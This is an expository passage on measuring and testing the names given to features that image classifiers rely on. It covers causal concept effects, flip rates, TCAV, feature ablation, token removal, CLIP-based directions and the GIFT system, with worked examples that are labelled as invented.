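### Effects, flips and gaps

Let x⁺ be an image with the attribute, x⁻ its copy without the attribute, and f(x) the classifier's output for one class. The individual causal effect of the attribute in that image is

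f(x⁺) − f(x⁻)

Goyal and colleagues trained a classifier to tell women from men on portraits in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. The classifier gave one portrait with glasses a 0.88 probability of "woman" and a generated copy without glasses 0.40, so the effect of the glasses was 0.48. For a classifier trained on more balanced data (60% and 40%), removing the glasses from another portrait changed the probability only from 0.94 to 0.92.

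The causal concept effect is the average of the individual effects:

CaCE = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)]

E is an average, and C is 1 if the attribute is present and 0 if it is absent. do(C = 1) means adding the attribute to the images rather than selecting images that already have it. Automated systems such as GIFT report this value for the names they propose.

The output f can be a probability or a logit, but probabilities hide effects on images that the classifier is already sure about. Suppose that removing the attribute lowers the logit of a two-class classifier by 2. If the logit was 1, the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.27. If it was 6.9, the probability falls only from 0.999 to 0.993. With many classes, a single logit can mislead too, because an edit that raises every logit equally leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The gap between the class's logit and the highest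 other logit avoids both problems.

Other measures count predictions. The flip rate is the number of images whose predicted class changes, divided by the number of edited images. The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency count only some of the images. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, explain portrait classifiers with the probability of sufficiency. For a class k, it is

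PS = P(prediction becomes k when someone adds the attribute | prediction was not k, attribute was absent)

The probability of necessity is the mirror image:

PN = P(prediction stops being k when someone removes the attribute | prediction was k, attribute was present)

Suppose an investigator removes the snow from 200 snowy photographs, 100 of which the classifier had labelled "Wolf". Forty of those 100 lose the label, and the other 160 photographs keep their original labels. The flip rate is 20% (40 of 200), but the probability of necessity is 40% (40 of 100). Anyone who reports only one of these figures should state which images it counts.

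Finally, the accuracy gap can be measured without editing images. It is the classifier's accuracy on images with the cue minus its accuracy on images without it.

All the edit-based measures assume that everything else stays fixed, but changing one factor can change others. In *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, Parafita and Vitrià (2019) let anything that the edited factor causes change with it. In their illustration, changing an object's shape also changes its size. By that rule, removing snow should also remove the light it reflects onto the animal. That edit is right for finding out what the classifier would predict if the snow had never fallen. To test whether "snow" names the feature the classifier uses, however, an investigator should keep the light as it was or edit it separately, because the classifier may be relying on the light instead.

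### Using a second classifier to detect the attribute

Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, start from the classifier instead of from a named edit. They use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a list of numbers and reconstructs it from them. Their program shifts these numbers in the direction that lowers the classifier's output, until the output has dropped by 0.6 or starts to rise again. It then runs other classifiers, each trained to detect one attribute, on the reconstructed image before and after the shift. The relative change is

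(change in the attribute detector's output) / (change in the original classifier's output)

A value of 1 means that the two outputs fall by the same amount, 0 means that the detector doesn't respond, and −1 means that its output rises as much as the other falls. Cohen and colleagues preferred this ratio to a correlation, which sometimes flagged detectors whose output had barely moved. Both images in each pair are reconstructions, so flaws that the autoencoder adds to every image largely cancel.

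To check the method, they built a faulty smile classifier by adding 0.3 times the output of an arched-eyebrow classifier to that of an ordinary smile classifier. In their example portrait, the relative change for arched eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97, and the eyebrows visibly changed in the edited image.

They also compared classifiers trained on Waterbirds, using detectors for water and land backgrounds:

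| Training method | Relative change, water | Relative change, land | AUC for waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.35 | −0.36 | 0.69 |
| Group DRO | 0.25 | −0.22 | 0.92 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.42 | −0.43 | 0.65 |

Just Train Twice gives extra weight to training images that a previous model misclassified. It is meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts, but here the relative changes grew. Relative change and AUC rank the models in the same order, which gives the measure some support, though there are only three models. The autoencoder also altered bird features poorly, so the edited images may not have changed everything the classifiers use.

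A high relative change still doesn't confirm that the attribute is named correctly, because the "water" detector may itself be misnamed. If it and the bird classifier both respond to blue, their outputs will fall together when the program removes blue from a picture. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest using several detectors trained on different datasets. Parafita and Vitrià raise another objection to images found by searching for changes that alter the prediction. Some of those changes may be there only because they make the real cause more likely. Editing the attribute directly avoids this problem, provided nothing else changes.

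### Changing the attribute gradually

Most of these measures compare two states of the attribute, present and absent. Penzel and Denzler, in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, change an attribute in small steps and track the classifier's output. Their image editor's guidance scale controls how strongly it follows a written instruction such as "change the fur color to black". Raising the scale step by step makes a pale dog's fur darker.

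Their score, the expected property gradient magnitude, is

S = (1/m) Σ |f′(x_j)|

Here x_1 to x_m are the images in order, and f′(x_j) is the slope of the output at image j. A program estimates the slope from neighbouring images, typically as half the difference between the outputs on either side. A score of 0.01 means the output moves by an average of one percentage point per step. With only two images, the score is |f(x⁺) − f(x⁻)|, the absolute value of the individual effect, as Penzel and Denzler show in an earlier version of the paper, *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025).

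Random fluctuations can also produce a high score. Penzel and Denzler therefore shuffle the outputs 10,000 times and compare the original score with the shuffled scores. Shuffling makes a smooth response jagged, so its original score differs clearly from the shuffled ones, whereas noise scores about the same in any order.

They tested the method on three classifiers of cats and dogs. One had ordinary training data, one had seen only dark cats and pale dogs, and one only pale cats and dark dogs. These are the scores for a photograph of a pale dog, first with its fur darkened and then with its background darkened:

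| Training data | Score for fur | Prediction changed | Score for background | Prediction changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0099 | No | 0.00060 | No |
| Dark cats, pale dogs | 0.0109 | Yes | 0.00006 | No |
| Pale cats, dark dogs | 0.0110 | Yes | 0.00013 | No |

All six scores were statistically significant, even the background score of 0.00006. With a long, smooth sequence of images, the test detects changes far too small to matter.

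The fur scores also differ little between the ordinary classifier and the biased ones. This may be because the score adds up movements in both directions, so an output that moves back and forth on one side of the decision boundary can score as high as one that crosses it once. The difference was clearer when the researchers lightened the fur of all the dark cats in the test set. The average score was 0.0015 for the ordinary classifier, 0.0047 for the one trained on dark cats, and 0.0031 for the one trained on dark dogs.

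The method also worked on a known shortcut in photographs of skin lesions, where coloured patches often appear beside harmless moles. Penzel and Denzler gradually blended such patches into ten photographs of melanomas, using five patches for each. Four networks scored between 0.0021 and 0.0053 after training on data in which half the moles had patches. The same designs scored at most 0.0006 when trained on data without patches. On average, the ResNet18 trained with patches switched from "melanoma" to the harmless class as the patch appeared.

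In another test, Penzel and Denzler used the score to predict whether an edit would change a classifier's output. For the two biased pet classifiers, it was right 84% and 82% of the time, while the best of six heat-map methods reached 68% and 67%. This comparison favours the score, because the researchers calculate it from the classifier's outputs along the same edit whose result it predicts. For the ordinary classifier, the score and the heat maps did about equally well, at 85% to 86%.

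However, the same guidance scale can turn one dog black and leave another grey, so it does not measure darkness. Predictions also changed at different settings in different photographs. The score depends on the step size too, so scores for two attributes are comparable only if their steps are in some sense equivalent.

### Where the measures disagree

An average of signed effects can hide strong reliance. Suppose removing a hat raises the output by 0.3 in half of the images and lowers it by 0.3 in the other half. The causal concept effect is 0, although the hat matters in every image. Averaging the absolute values gives 0.3, but because absolute values can't cancel, even random disturbances from the image editor produce a positive average. It is best to plot the individual effects and, if they form two groups, to find out how the images in one group differ from those in the other.

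A flip rate misses any change in score that doesn't cross the decision boundary. When Penzel and Denzler darkened the pale dog, the ordinary classifier's score for "cat" rose but its prediction stayed "dog", so the flip rate would have shown no effect of fur colour. Such an effect can still matter on a blurred photograph, where the classifier is already less certain. Conversely, a tiny effect can flip many predictions if most images lie close to the boundary.

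Comparing only two states can also miss a response that rises and falls. Penzel and Denzler rotated toy animals on a turntable and measured how well CLIP matched each view to the right description. The match was best from the side and worst from the front and back. Someone who compared only front and back views would probably conclude that orientation has little effect.

An accuracy gap on collected images mixes the effect of the cue with the effects of whatever accompanies it. Goyal and colleagues measured a related error in ConExp, which is the causal concept effect computed without editing the images: the average output for images with the attribute minus the average for images without it. They knew the true effect because they had made the images themselves, either coloured bars or photographs of bathrooms and showers with an object pasted in. They also estimated the effect with a generative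 network that encodes an image and reproduces it with the attribute changed.

| Images | Attribute in each class | True effect | ConExp | Learned editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Rooms | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Rooms | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.35 |

In the first row, the classifier ignored colour completely, but its average outputs for red and green bars still differed by 0.21 because more of the red bars were horizontal. An accuracy gap can mislead in the same way. Stamping the cue onto existing test pictures, as in the carton watermark experiments, avoids this confounding.

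The last column shows the opposite error. Where the true effects were largest, the learned editor's estimates were only about half as large. When Goyal and colleagues compared pairs of wholly generated images instead, the estimates were much closer to the true effects, at 0.59 and 0.65.

### A worked example

The following example and all its numbers are invented. A classifier responds to pale ground, but the investigator doesn't know this and wants to test the name "snow". She has 200 photographs of wolves on snow, all of which the classifier labels "Wolf". An image editor makes three new versions of each:

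- The named edit replaces the snow with brown grass.
- The edit for a rival name, "pale ground", keeps the snow but makes it dark and dirty.
- The control edit replaces the snow with different snow.

She subtracts the probability of "Wolf" after each edit from the probability before it. Replacing the snow with grass lowers the probability by 0.32 on average and changes the prediction in 90 photographs, a flip rate of 45%. The control lowers it by 0.04 on average and changes six predictions, a flip rate of 3%. The effect beyond the control is therefore 0.32 − 0.04 = 0.28.

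To find out how precise this is, she calculates the difference between the two drops for each photograph. These differences have a standard deviation of 0.27, so the 95% confidence interval is

0.28 ± 1.96 × 0.27/√200 = 0.28 ± 0.04

or 0.24 to 0.32. The formula assumes that the photographs are independent. Ten pictures of the same wolf taken in one minute should count as one.

Darkening the snow lowers the probability by only 0.13, 0.09 more than the control does, and the flip rate is 14%. By either measure, "snow" appears to be about three times as good a name as "pale ground", even though the classifier actually relies on pale ground.

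The image editor caused this result. People who haven't seen the classifier's outputs check the edited photographs and find that the grass edit worked in 160, but the darkening edit worked in only 50 and left the snow white in the rest. Where the edits worked, the average drop is 0.39 for the grass edit and 0.40 for the darkening edit. The control's drop on the same photographs is 0.04, so the effects beyond the control are 0.35 and 0.36.

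Dividing the uncorrected effect by the success rate is a quick check on this correction. It should give the same result if failed edits change the output only as much as the control does. Here, 0.28/0.80 = 0.35 and 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. A large disagreement would suggest that the failed edits had changed something else, or that the photographs on which the editor succeeded were unusual.

After the correction, the names "snow" and "pale ground" are tied, because turning snow into brown grass also removes the pale ground. To separate them, the investigator replaces the snow with white sand, which keeps the ground pale. The last column gives the drop beyond the control, with its 95% interval, for the edits that worked.

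| Edit | Edits that worked | Average drop, all 200 | Flip rate, all 200 | Drop beyond control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow to brown grass | 160 | 0.32 | 45% | 0.35 (0.31 to 0.39) |
| Snow made dark and dirty | 50 | 0.13 | 14% | 0.36 (0.29 to 0.43) |
| Snow to white sand | 150 | 0.05 | 4% | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.03) |
| Snow to different snow (control) | 200 | 0.04 | 3% | |

The classifier still outputs "Wolf" almost every time when white sand replaces the snow, so "snow" is the wrong name for the feature. "Pale ground" fits all the results, but darkening the snow also darkens the whole picture, so a further control should darken an equally large area of sky.

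### Deciding whether the name passes

An explicit rule for such decisions comes from research on text. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, test shortcuts in text classifiers, including ones that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A language model proposes patterns, such as a negation in the second sentence, and writes each one as a short program that returns true or false for any text. Another step rewrites sentences so that the program returns false while the correct label stays the same. The classifier counts as using the pattern if the rewriting meets three conditions:

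- It lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average.
- The change is statistically significant at the 0.01 level in a paired test.
- The change is in the expected direction.

Of ten patterns that predicted the label in the training data, nine passed the test for the language model BERT and six for a similar model, RoBERTa. The only pattern that failed for both had the strongest association with its label. Removing it lowered the probability by an average of 7.4 points, well above the minimum, but there were only 27 usable pairs and the result was not significant. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this consistent with the models not using the pattern. But they also calculate that the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size, so it seems fairer to call the result undecided.

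A rule for images can keep these three conditions, but it needs several additions:

1. People have to check the edits. Ravuru and Srivastava can run a program to confirm that a negation is gone, but no equally reliable program exists for "snow".
2. The minimum should apply to the effect beyond the control. The whole confidence interval should lie above a minimum that the investigator fixed in advance.
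3. At least one edit has to separate the name from each serious rival. Ravuru and Srivastava note that a rewritten sentence can differ in other ways too, so the measured effect is an upper bound on the pattern's own contribution. With images, that excess can be the entire effect, as it was for "snow".
4. The editor itself has to pass a test. Goyal and colleagues propose changing the object that defines the class, which should have a large effect, and a dummy attribute unrelated to the label, which should have none. When they did this with coloured digits, changing the digit gave an effect of 0.152 on a scale with a maximum of 0.2, and the dummy gave 0.003. They warn that passing doesn't prove an estimate correct, but failing suggests that it is substantially wrong.
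5. The result should hold with a second way of editing, and for both removing and adding the attribute.

The rule should also allow three verdicts. A name passes if it meets all the conditions. It fails if the edits were shown to work and the whole interval for their effect lies below the minimum. Anything else is undecided and needs more images or a better editor. With a minimum of 0.05, "snow" fails in the invented example because the interval for white sand ends at 0.03. "Pale ground" remains undecided until the investigator has darkened the sky as a control, repeated the darkening with another editor, and added pale ground to photographs that lack it.

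## Testing the name inside the network

An investigator who has the network's weights can test a name without editing images. She can change any of a layer's activations by an exact amount, run the remaining layers and read the new logit. This avoids the seams and incomplete edits that image editing can leave. But she has to show separately that the activations she changed represent snow, whereas anyone can see whether the snow is gone from an edited photograph.

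### Learning a direction from example images

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV, the method that gave a high score to the colour of the bars in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues. It works as follows:

1. The investigator collects images that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random images.
2. A program records the activations a that both sets produce at one layer.
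3. It trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The vector v perpendicular to the boundary, on the concept's side, is the concept activation vector (CAV).
4. For each image of a class k, it calculates S = ∇h_k(a) · v, where h_k is the function by which the remaining layers turn activations into the logit for k. S is the rate at which the logit changes as the activations move along v.
5. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S is positive.

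A score of 0.9 for "striped" and "zebra" means that a tiny step towards "striped" would raise the zebra logit for 90% of the zebra photographs. The score doesn't measure the size of the rise, so a concept that raises the logit only slightly for every photograph still gets 1.0.

Any two sets of images, even random ones, produce a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training with different random images, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This test removed a "dotted" concept that had scored high for zebras in one layer.

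They also tested TCAV on networks trained with photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers that had a word written at the bottom. The networks differed in how often the word matched the picture during training. Accuracy on photographs without captions showed how much each network relied on the picture, and for cabs and cucumbers the TCAV scores closely followed that accuracy. By contrast, 50 crowdworkers who looked at heat maps correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, which is about chance. The test suited TCAV, however, because the researchers could make examples of the caption alone by scrambling all the other pixels, which isn't possible for a feature like the snow in a snowfield.

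### What else the direction contains

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) show in *Explaining Explainability* that a test for one concept can pick up another that occurs with it. They generated pictures of simple shapes and controlled which colours, textures and shapes appeared together. In one version, triangles were the only red shapes. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" then pointed in partly the same direction, and "red" got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", which is not defined by colour. The network recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so the researchers think it unlikely that it used red. But red could still have a small effect on the logit without causing errors, and recolouring the triangles would reveal it.

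Concepts that exclude each other tended to get opposing vectors, so the vector for "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green". A "snow" vector could also mean "not grass", and a positive score might show only that the classifier treats grass as evidence against "Wolf". Vectors can also encode location, so if all the example photographs have snow along the lower edge, the vector may stand for snow in that position.

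The result also depends on the layer tested. In one network, the concept "cross" seemed to raise the logit for "solid red squares" at one layer and lower it at another. Nicolson and colleagues rated agreement between layers from 0 (evenly split) to 1 (unanimous). For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, 14% of the ratings were 0.5 or lower.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* that different sets of labelled example images led to very different explanations, and that the concepts were often harder to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain.

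The images *without* the concept matter just as much. For a melanoma classifier, Nicolson and colleagues trained vectors for medical concepts such as irregular streaks. When they used random images as the contrast, the linear classifiers were right only 50–65% of the time, so some had learned almost nothing. Accuracy rose to 60–75% with lesions that experts had marked as lacking the concept. For possible shortcuts, such as a ruler or dark corners, accuracy was 80–90%. The TCAV scores for "ruler" and "irregular streaks" would therefore be hard to compare, because the direction for "ruler" is better defined.

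### Switching off labelled features

A TCAV score is based on tiny changes to a layer's activations, whereas ablation sets part of the activity to zero. Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so recent studies tend to ablate features instead. A sparse autoencoder converts a layer's activations into a longer list of numbers, and each entry in that list is a feature. A person labels a feature from the images that activate it. A program then sets it to zero, converts the list back into activations and runs the rest of the network. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares this to the knockout experiments in which geneticists disable a gene to learn its function.

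The autoencoder reproduces the activations imperfectly, so inserting its output can change the logit even with every feature left in place. A fair test therefore compares the logit from the reconstruction with the feature to the logit from the reconstruction without it.

Ablating a feature can have very little effect on the model's output. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports ablations of eight features in an aircraft classifier. Suppressing a feature only where it was most active in the image lowered the correct class's logit by an average of 0.007. Suppressing it everywhere had a larger effect but changed no predictions. Blurring the corresponding part of the image had a much larger effect. The paper concludes that the evidence is spread over many features and places. A small effect from one ablation therefore doesn't show that the feature's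 name is wrong, because other features may carry the same information.

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) instead switches off whole groups of features. In each layer, it selects the features whose average activation is higher on images with the spurious attribute than on images without it, by at least a chosen threshold. This catches redundant features for the attribute, but also features for anything that accompanies it. A group chosen by comparing photographs with and without snow would probably include features for pale ground and flat light.

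A large effect also needs to be compared with the ablation's effect on other outputs. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of autoencoder features in a toy model, divides the drop in the intended output by the average change in all the others. A ratio near 1 means that the ablation did only general damage. The audit also notes that even a perfect match between a learned feature and a true one is only a correlation until someone intervenes. Null results can mislead too. In one of the audit's checks, steering in the wrong direction pushed a value below zero, the network's output stage clipped it, and the measured effect was exactly 0.

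In *Editing a Classifier by Rewriting Its Prediction Rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) made a network treat one concept as another instead of deleting a feature. They replaced the road in a photograph of a police van with snow, then changed the weights of one layer so that its response to the snowy region matched its earlier response to the road. With this single example, the network got better at recognising several other kinds of vehicle in snow. The change caused only three more errors on 246 ImageNet test images with snow, so it did little general damage. But the snow texture that defined "snow" in the example is also pale, so testing whether the change also affects how the network treats white sand would show how specific it was.

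### Removing image tokens

Vision transformers let researchers remove parts of an image from the model's input, an intervention between editing pixels and changing features. A common type cuts the image into 196 square patches and turns each into a vector, called a token. It accepts any number of tokens, so a program can leave some out without replacing them with grey or blurred pixels. This avoids missingness bias, in which the network responds to the replacement rather than to the absence of the original content.

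In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) remove one token at a time and record how much the model's confidence in the correct class falls. They divide the largest fall for a token outside the object's bounding box by the largest fall for one inside it. A ratio above 1 means the most influential token lies outside the box.

On photographs that all three tested models classified correctly, the average was 0.64 for an ordinary transformer and 0.35 for DINO, which has the same architecture but learned its features without labels. The classes with the highest averages for the ordinary transformer included "space bar" (4.99) and "puck" (3.84), for which other methods had also suggested shortcuts. In some photographs, the most influential tokens covered a watermark.

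Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a bounding box is only a proxy for the relevant features, and that they haven't checked the ratio against known shortcuts. Removing single tokens is also a limited way to test a name. A token contains everything in its patch, so removing it can't show whether the model uses snow or whiteness. And if snow fills 50 patches, removing one may change little because the other 49 remain. An investigator should remove all the snowy tokens together and, as a control, remove the same number from elsewhere in the background.

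### Directions computed from a phrase

CLIP makes it possible to derive a direction from words, without example images of the concept. FaithTrace, the method that chose "orange mottled plumage" for the brambling, uses the same map as Text-To-Concept and TEXTER, h(z) = Wz + b, from the classifier's features z to CLIP's space. Yamauchi and colleagues then ask which small change in z would most increase the similarity between h(z) and the phrase. The answer is the gradient of the similarity:

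v = Wᵀ(t − s·u) / ‖Wz + b‖

Here t is CLIP's vector for the phrase and u is the mapped image vector, both scaled to length 1, and s is their cosine similarity. Subtracting s·u leaves the part of the phrase's vector that the image's own vector doesn't already contain, and Wᵀ carries it back into the classifier's feature space. The program scales v to length 1 and calculates the directional derivative of the logit g_c for the predicted class:

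directional score = ∇g_c(z) · v

An invented example with two features shows why this can differ from similarity. Suppose h leaves the features unchanged, z is (3, 4), and the logit is twice the first feature plus the second. Phrase A has the vector (1, 0) and phrase B has (0, 1).

| Phrase | Similarity to image | Direction v | Directional score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.0 |
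| B | 0.8 | (−0.8, 0.6) | −1.0 |

Phrase B fits the image better, but moving towards it lowers the logit. Text-To-Concept would choose B and FaithTrace would choose A.

FaithTrace calculates the score for 130 candidate phrases and returns the highest. These are the results for the top phrase on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50:

| How the phrase was chosen | Mean directional score | Share of negative scores |
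|---|---|---|
| At random from the candidates | −0.041 | 0.855 |
| Text-To-Concept | 0.014 | 0.390 |
| TEXTER | 0.031 | 0.254 |
| FaithTrace | 0.060 | 0.036 |

FaithTrace selects phrases by the same quantity that the table reports, so its lead is not independent evidence. No other way of choosing from the same candidates could get a higher mean. The 0.036 is the fraction of photographs for which the list failed, meaning that none of the 130 phrases had a positive score.

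The other rows are more informative. If the directions match the meanings of the phrases, in 39% of cases the phrase most similar to the photograph describes a change that would lower the logit. This supports the case against using similarity to measure influence. The first row is odd, however, because most of the candidates lower the logit even though they are supposed to describe the class or the photograph. The classifier may use few of the features they describe. Or moving towards a general phrase such as "perching bird" may make the features less typical of a particular species, in which case a negative score doesn't mean that the classifier treats perching as evidence against that species.

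Yamauchi and colleagues also moved the features further, by 1% to 32% of their length, both towards the phrase and away from it. They measured confidence as the gap between the class's logit and the highest other logit. FaithTrace did best again, though with the same directions. For DINO ViT-S/8, moving towards randomly chosen phrases lowered confidence by a total of 0.07 over the six step sizes, and moving away lowered it by 0.13. Large steps evidently reduce confidence in either direction, so a fall after moving away from a phrase is weak evidence for that phrase. Moving towards FaithTrace's phrases also raised confidence, by 0.11 in total, which is harder to explain as general damage.

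The test's result depends on the map from the classifier's features to CLIP's. Yamauchi and colleagues trained this map on a fifth of ImageNet's training images, in which snow is nearly always pale. If a classifier represents paleness but not snow, the map would use paleness to predict the part of CLIP's vector that stands for snow. The direction for "snow" would then point at paleness, and the phrase would get a high score although it is the wrong name.

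The class itself can cause a similar error. ResNet-50's last layer is linear, so ∇g_c is the list of weights for the class. A phrase therefore tends to score high if its CLIP vector points the same way as the mapped weights. In one example, a transformer or convolutional network mislabelled a jay as "little blue heron", and FaithTrace returned "wetland habitat". Most training photographs of that heron show wetlands, and the researchers conclude that the background misled the classifier. That is plausible, but CLIP presumably associates herons with wetlands too. Changing the background of the jay photograph would test the explanation.

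To check the directions, the researchers generated images whose features matched the shifted ones. The images for "perched on rock" contained rock-like textures, which is some evidence that the map works. But the images for "vibrant blue plumage" emphasised both colour and feathers, so they can't show which of the two the direction represents.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) describes a method that depends less on any one wording. The method averages CLIP's vectors for several captions that mention the concept, and learns a second map from CLIP's space back to the vision model. But averaging can't remove an association that all the captions share.

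### Effects through a path the network does not use

Even a direction that closely tracks snow can give a false result. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this problem for activation patching, which takes the part of one input's activity that lies along a direction and copies it into another input's activity. The paper studies language models, but the arithmetic is the same for images.

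In an invented example, a network has three internal numbers and a "Wolf" logit equal to twice the second number plus the third. The first number detects snow, but later layers don't use it. The second is zero for every ordinary photograph. The third detects pale ground.

| Photograph | First | Second | Third | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean snow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dark, dirty snow | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
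| White sand | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dark grass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dark grass after patching | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The network uses pale ground, not snow. An investigator tests a "snow" direction made of equal parts of the first and second numbers. Activity along this direction is high for both snowy photographs and zero for the others, so it looks like a good snow detector. Patching it from clean snow into dark grass splits the difference of 1 equally between the two numbers, and the logit rises from 0 to 1. Patching from dirty snow would have the same effect, even though the logit for dirty snow itself is 0.

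The first number correlated with snow, but the second caused the effect, at a value that no real photograph produces. Testing several directions at once doesn't prevent this illusion, which also occurs in larger subspaces. The investigator can look for it by splitting the direction into the part that has no effect on later layers and the rest, which in this case doesn't vary with snow. She should also check that the altered activations stay within the range that ordinary photographs produce.

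### Controls

The simplest control repeats the intervention with random directions of the same length in the same layer. Nicolson and colleagues use both arbitrary vectors and CAVs trained on random sets of images. The random CAVs are probably the stricter control, since they reflect how real images differ. Nicolson and colleagues also compare TCAV scores with the average for random CAVs instead of with 0.5, which accounts for layers where most directions raise the logit. The random baseline in the FaithTrace experiments uses random phrases written for the photograph or its class, so it is a different control.

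Comparison with random directions can't show whether a name fits better than its rivals. To test this, Kim and colleagues propose relative CAVs, where the linear classifier is trained on two concepts, such as snow and white sand, instead of one concept and random images. Both sets are pale, so paleness should largely drop out of the vector. With FaithTrace, an investigator can add "white sand" and "pale ground" to the candidates and check whether "snow" still scores higher.

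Edited images can show whether a direction matches its name. If replacing snow with white sand leaves the activity along the "snow" direction unchanged, the direction is tracking something that snow and white sand share. Edited images can also show how the direction should affect the output. When Santurkar and colleagues changed the appearance of grass in ImageNet photographs, one network's accuracy on "croquet ball" fell by 25%, while its accuracy on "collie" stayed the same. Moving that network's features away from "grass" should therefore lower the logit for croquet balls much more than the logit for collies.

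If an internal test shows a strong effect and well-checked image edits show none, the direction is probably mislabelled, or the intervention has activated a path through the network that ordinary photographs don't activate. If the edits have an effect and the internal test doesn't, the cue may be spread over several features, as in the aircraft classifier, and the investigator should remove them as a group before rejecting the name.

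## Automated systems that propose a name and test it

Most of the programs described so far either propose a name or test a supplied one. GIFT and SAIA do both, and they have been tested on classifiers whose real rule was known, so we can check how often the final name was right.

### How GIFT works

In *GIFT*, Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2024) describe a system with five stages:

1. For each of a set of images, a program makes a counterfactual copy, guided by the classifier, in which a small visible change flips the prediction.
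2. A vision-language model describes the difference between the two pictures, for example "the red metal ball became brown".
3. A language model reads all these descriptions, along with the predictions before and after each change, and proposes general rules.
4. An image editor tests the concept in each rule by adding it to images that lack it and removing it from images that have it.
5. The system or its user combines concepts and tests the combinations in the same way.

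The third stage is needed because a single change is ambiguous. If changing the red metal ball to brown flips the prediction, the classifier could be responding to red objects, to red metal objects, or to brown objects as a sign of the other class.

Editing is slow, so the fourth stage begins with a filter. A vision-language model records which images contain the concept c, and a program calculates

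I(c; y) / H(c)

Here y is the predicted class, H(c) is the uncertainty about whether an image contains the concept, and I(c; y) is the amount by which knowing the prediction reduces that uncertainty. The ratio is 0 if the concept and the prediction are unrelated and 1 if the prediction determines whether the concept is present. Only concepts with a high ratio go on to the image editor.

For those, GIFT calculates the causal concept effect from predicted classes, not probabilities. The result is the share of images whose class changes in the expected direction, minus the share whose class changes the other way.

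### Twelve classifiers with known rules

The first test used CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with simple objects in various colours, shapes and materials. Zablocki and colleagues trained classifiers to detect whether a scene contained, say, a cyan object. They used six rules and two network designs, and counted a trial as a success if the true rule had the largest effect of all the rules GIFT proposed. GIFT succeeded in 11 of 12 trials. These are the effects of the true rules:

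| True rule | ResNet-34 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Cyan object | 62% | 63% |
| Purple object | 71% | 70% |
| Metal object | 24% | 37% |
| Rubber object | 30% | 31% |
| Red metal object | Not proposed | 71% |
| Yellow rubber object | 67% | 72% |

If the classifiers followed their rules perfectly and every edit worked, all of these figures would be 100%. Failed edits probably explain much of the shortfall, because the formula divides by all edited images, including the failed ones. The pattern in the table fits this explanation. CLEVR has only two materials, so a typical scene contains several metal objects, and the editor has to remove all of them to change the answer. By contrast, a scene rarely has more than one or two cyan objects.

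A completely correct name can therefore have an effect of 24%, and a fixed threshold of 50% would have rejected four of the eleven correct rules. The effects are more useful for ranking the names proposed for one classifier, although even then a name can rank lower just because the feature it describes is harder to edit.

Comparing paired images also helped GIFT find the rules. It found only 4 of the 12 when Zablocki and colleagues had a model caption each image separately instead of describing the difference between the two.

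### The red metal object

In the twelfth trial, a ResNet-34 had learned to detect red metal objects, but the language model proposed only "red object" and "metal object". In the editing test, these had effects of 43% and 12%. Zablocki and colleagues then tested "a red object or a metal object", which had an effect of 17%, and "red metal object", which had an effect of 62%.

Without the last test, "red object" would have looked like a success, because its effect was larger than those of the four correct rules about metal and rubber in the table. An invented example with 100 scenes and a perfect editor shows how a partial name can have such a large effect. Suppose 40 scenes contain a red metal object, 20 contain red objects made only of rubber, and 40 contain nothing red. Ninety of the 100 scenes contain a metal object. Half of the red objects the editor adds are metal, and one in eight of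 the metal objects it adds is red.

| Proposed name | Scenes where the editor removes it | Class changes | Scenes where the editor adds it | Class changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red object | 60 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 60% |
| Metal object | 90 | 40 | 10 | 1 | 41% |
| Red metal object | 40 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 100% |

Both partial names have large effects because removing either kind of object also removes the red metal ones. "Red object" does better because a newly added red object is often metal, while a newly added metal object is rarely red.

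The scenes where the class did not change show which word is missing. The editor removed red rubber in 20 of them and added it in another 20. An investigator who confirmed that the edits had worked and then looked through these scenes would probably notice the material. Inspecting the scenes is a more direct way to complete a partial name than trying combinations, and it also works when the missing word isn't among the candidates.

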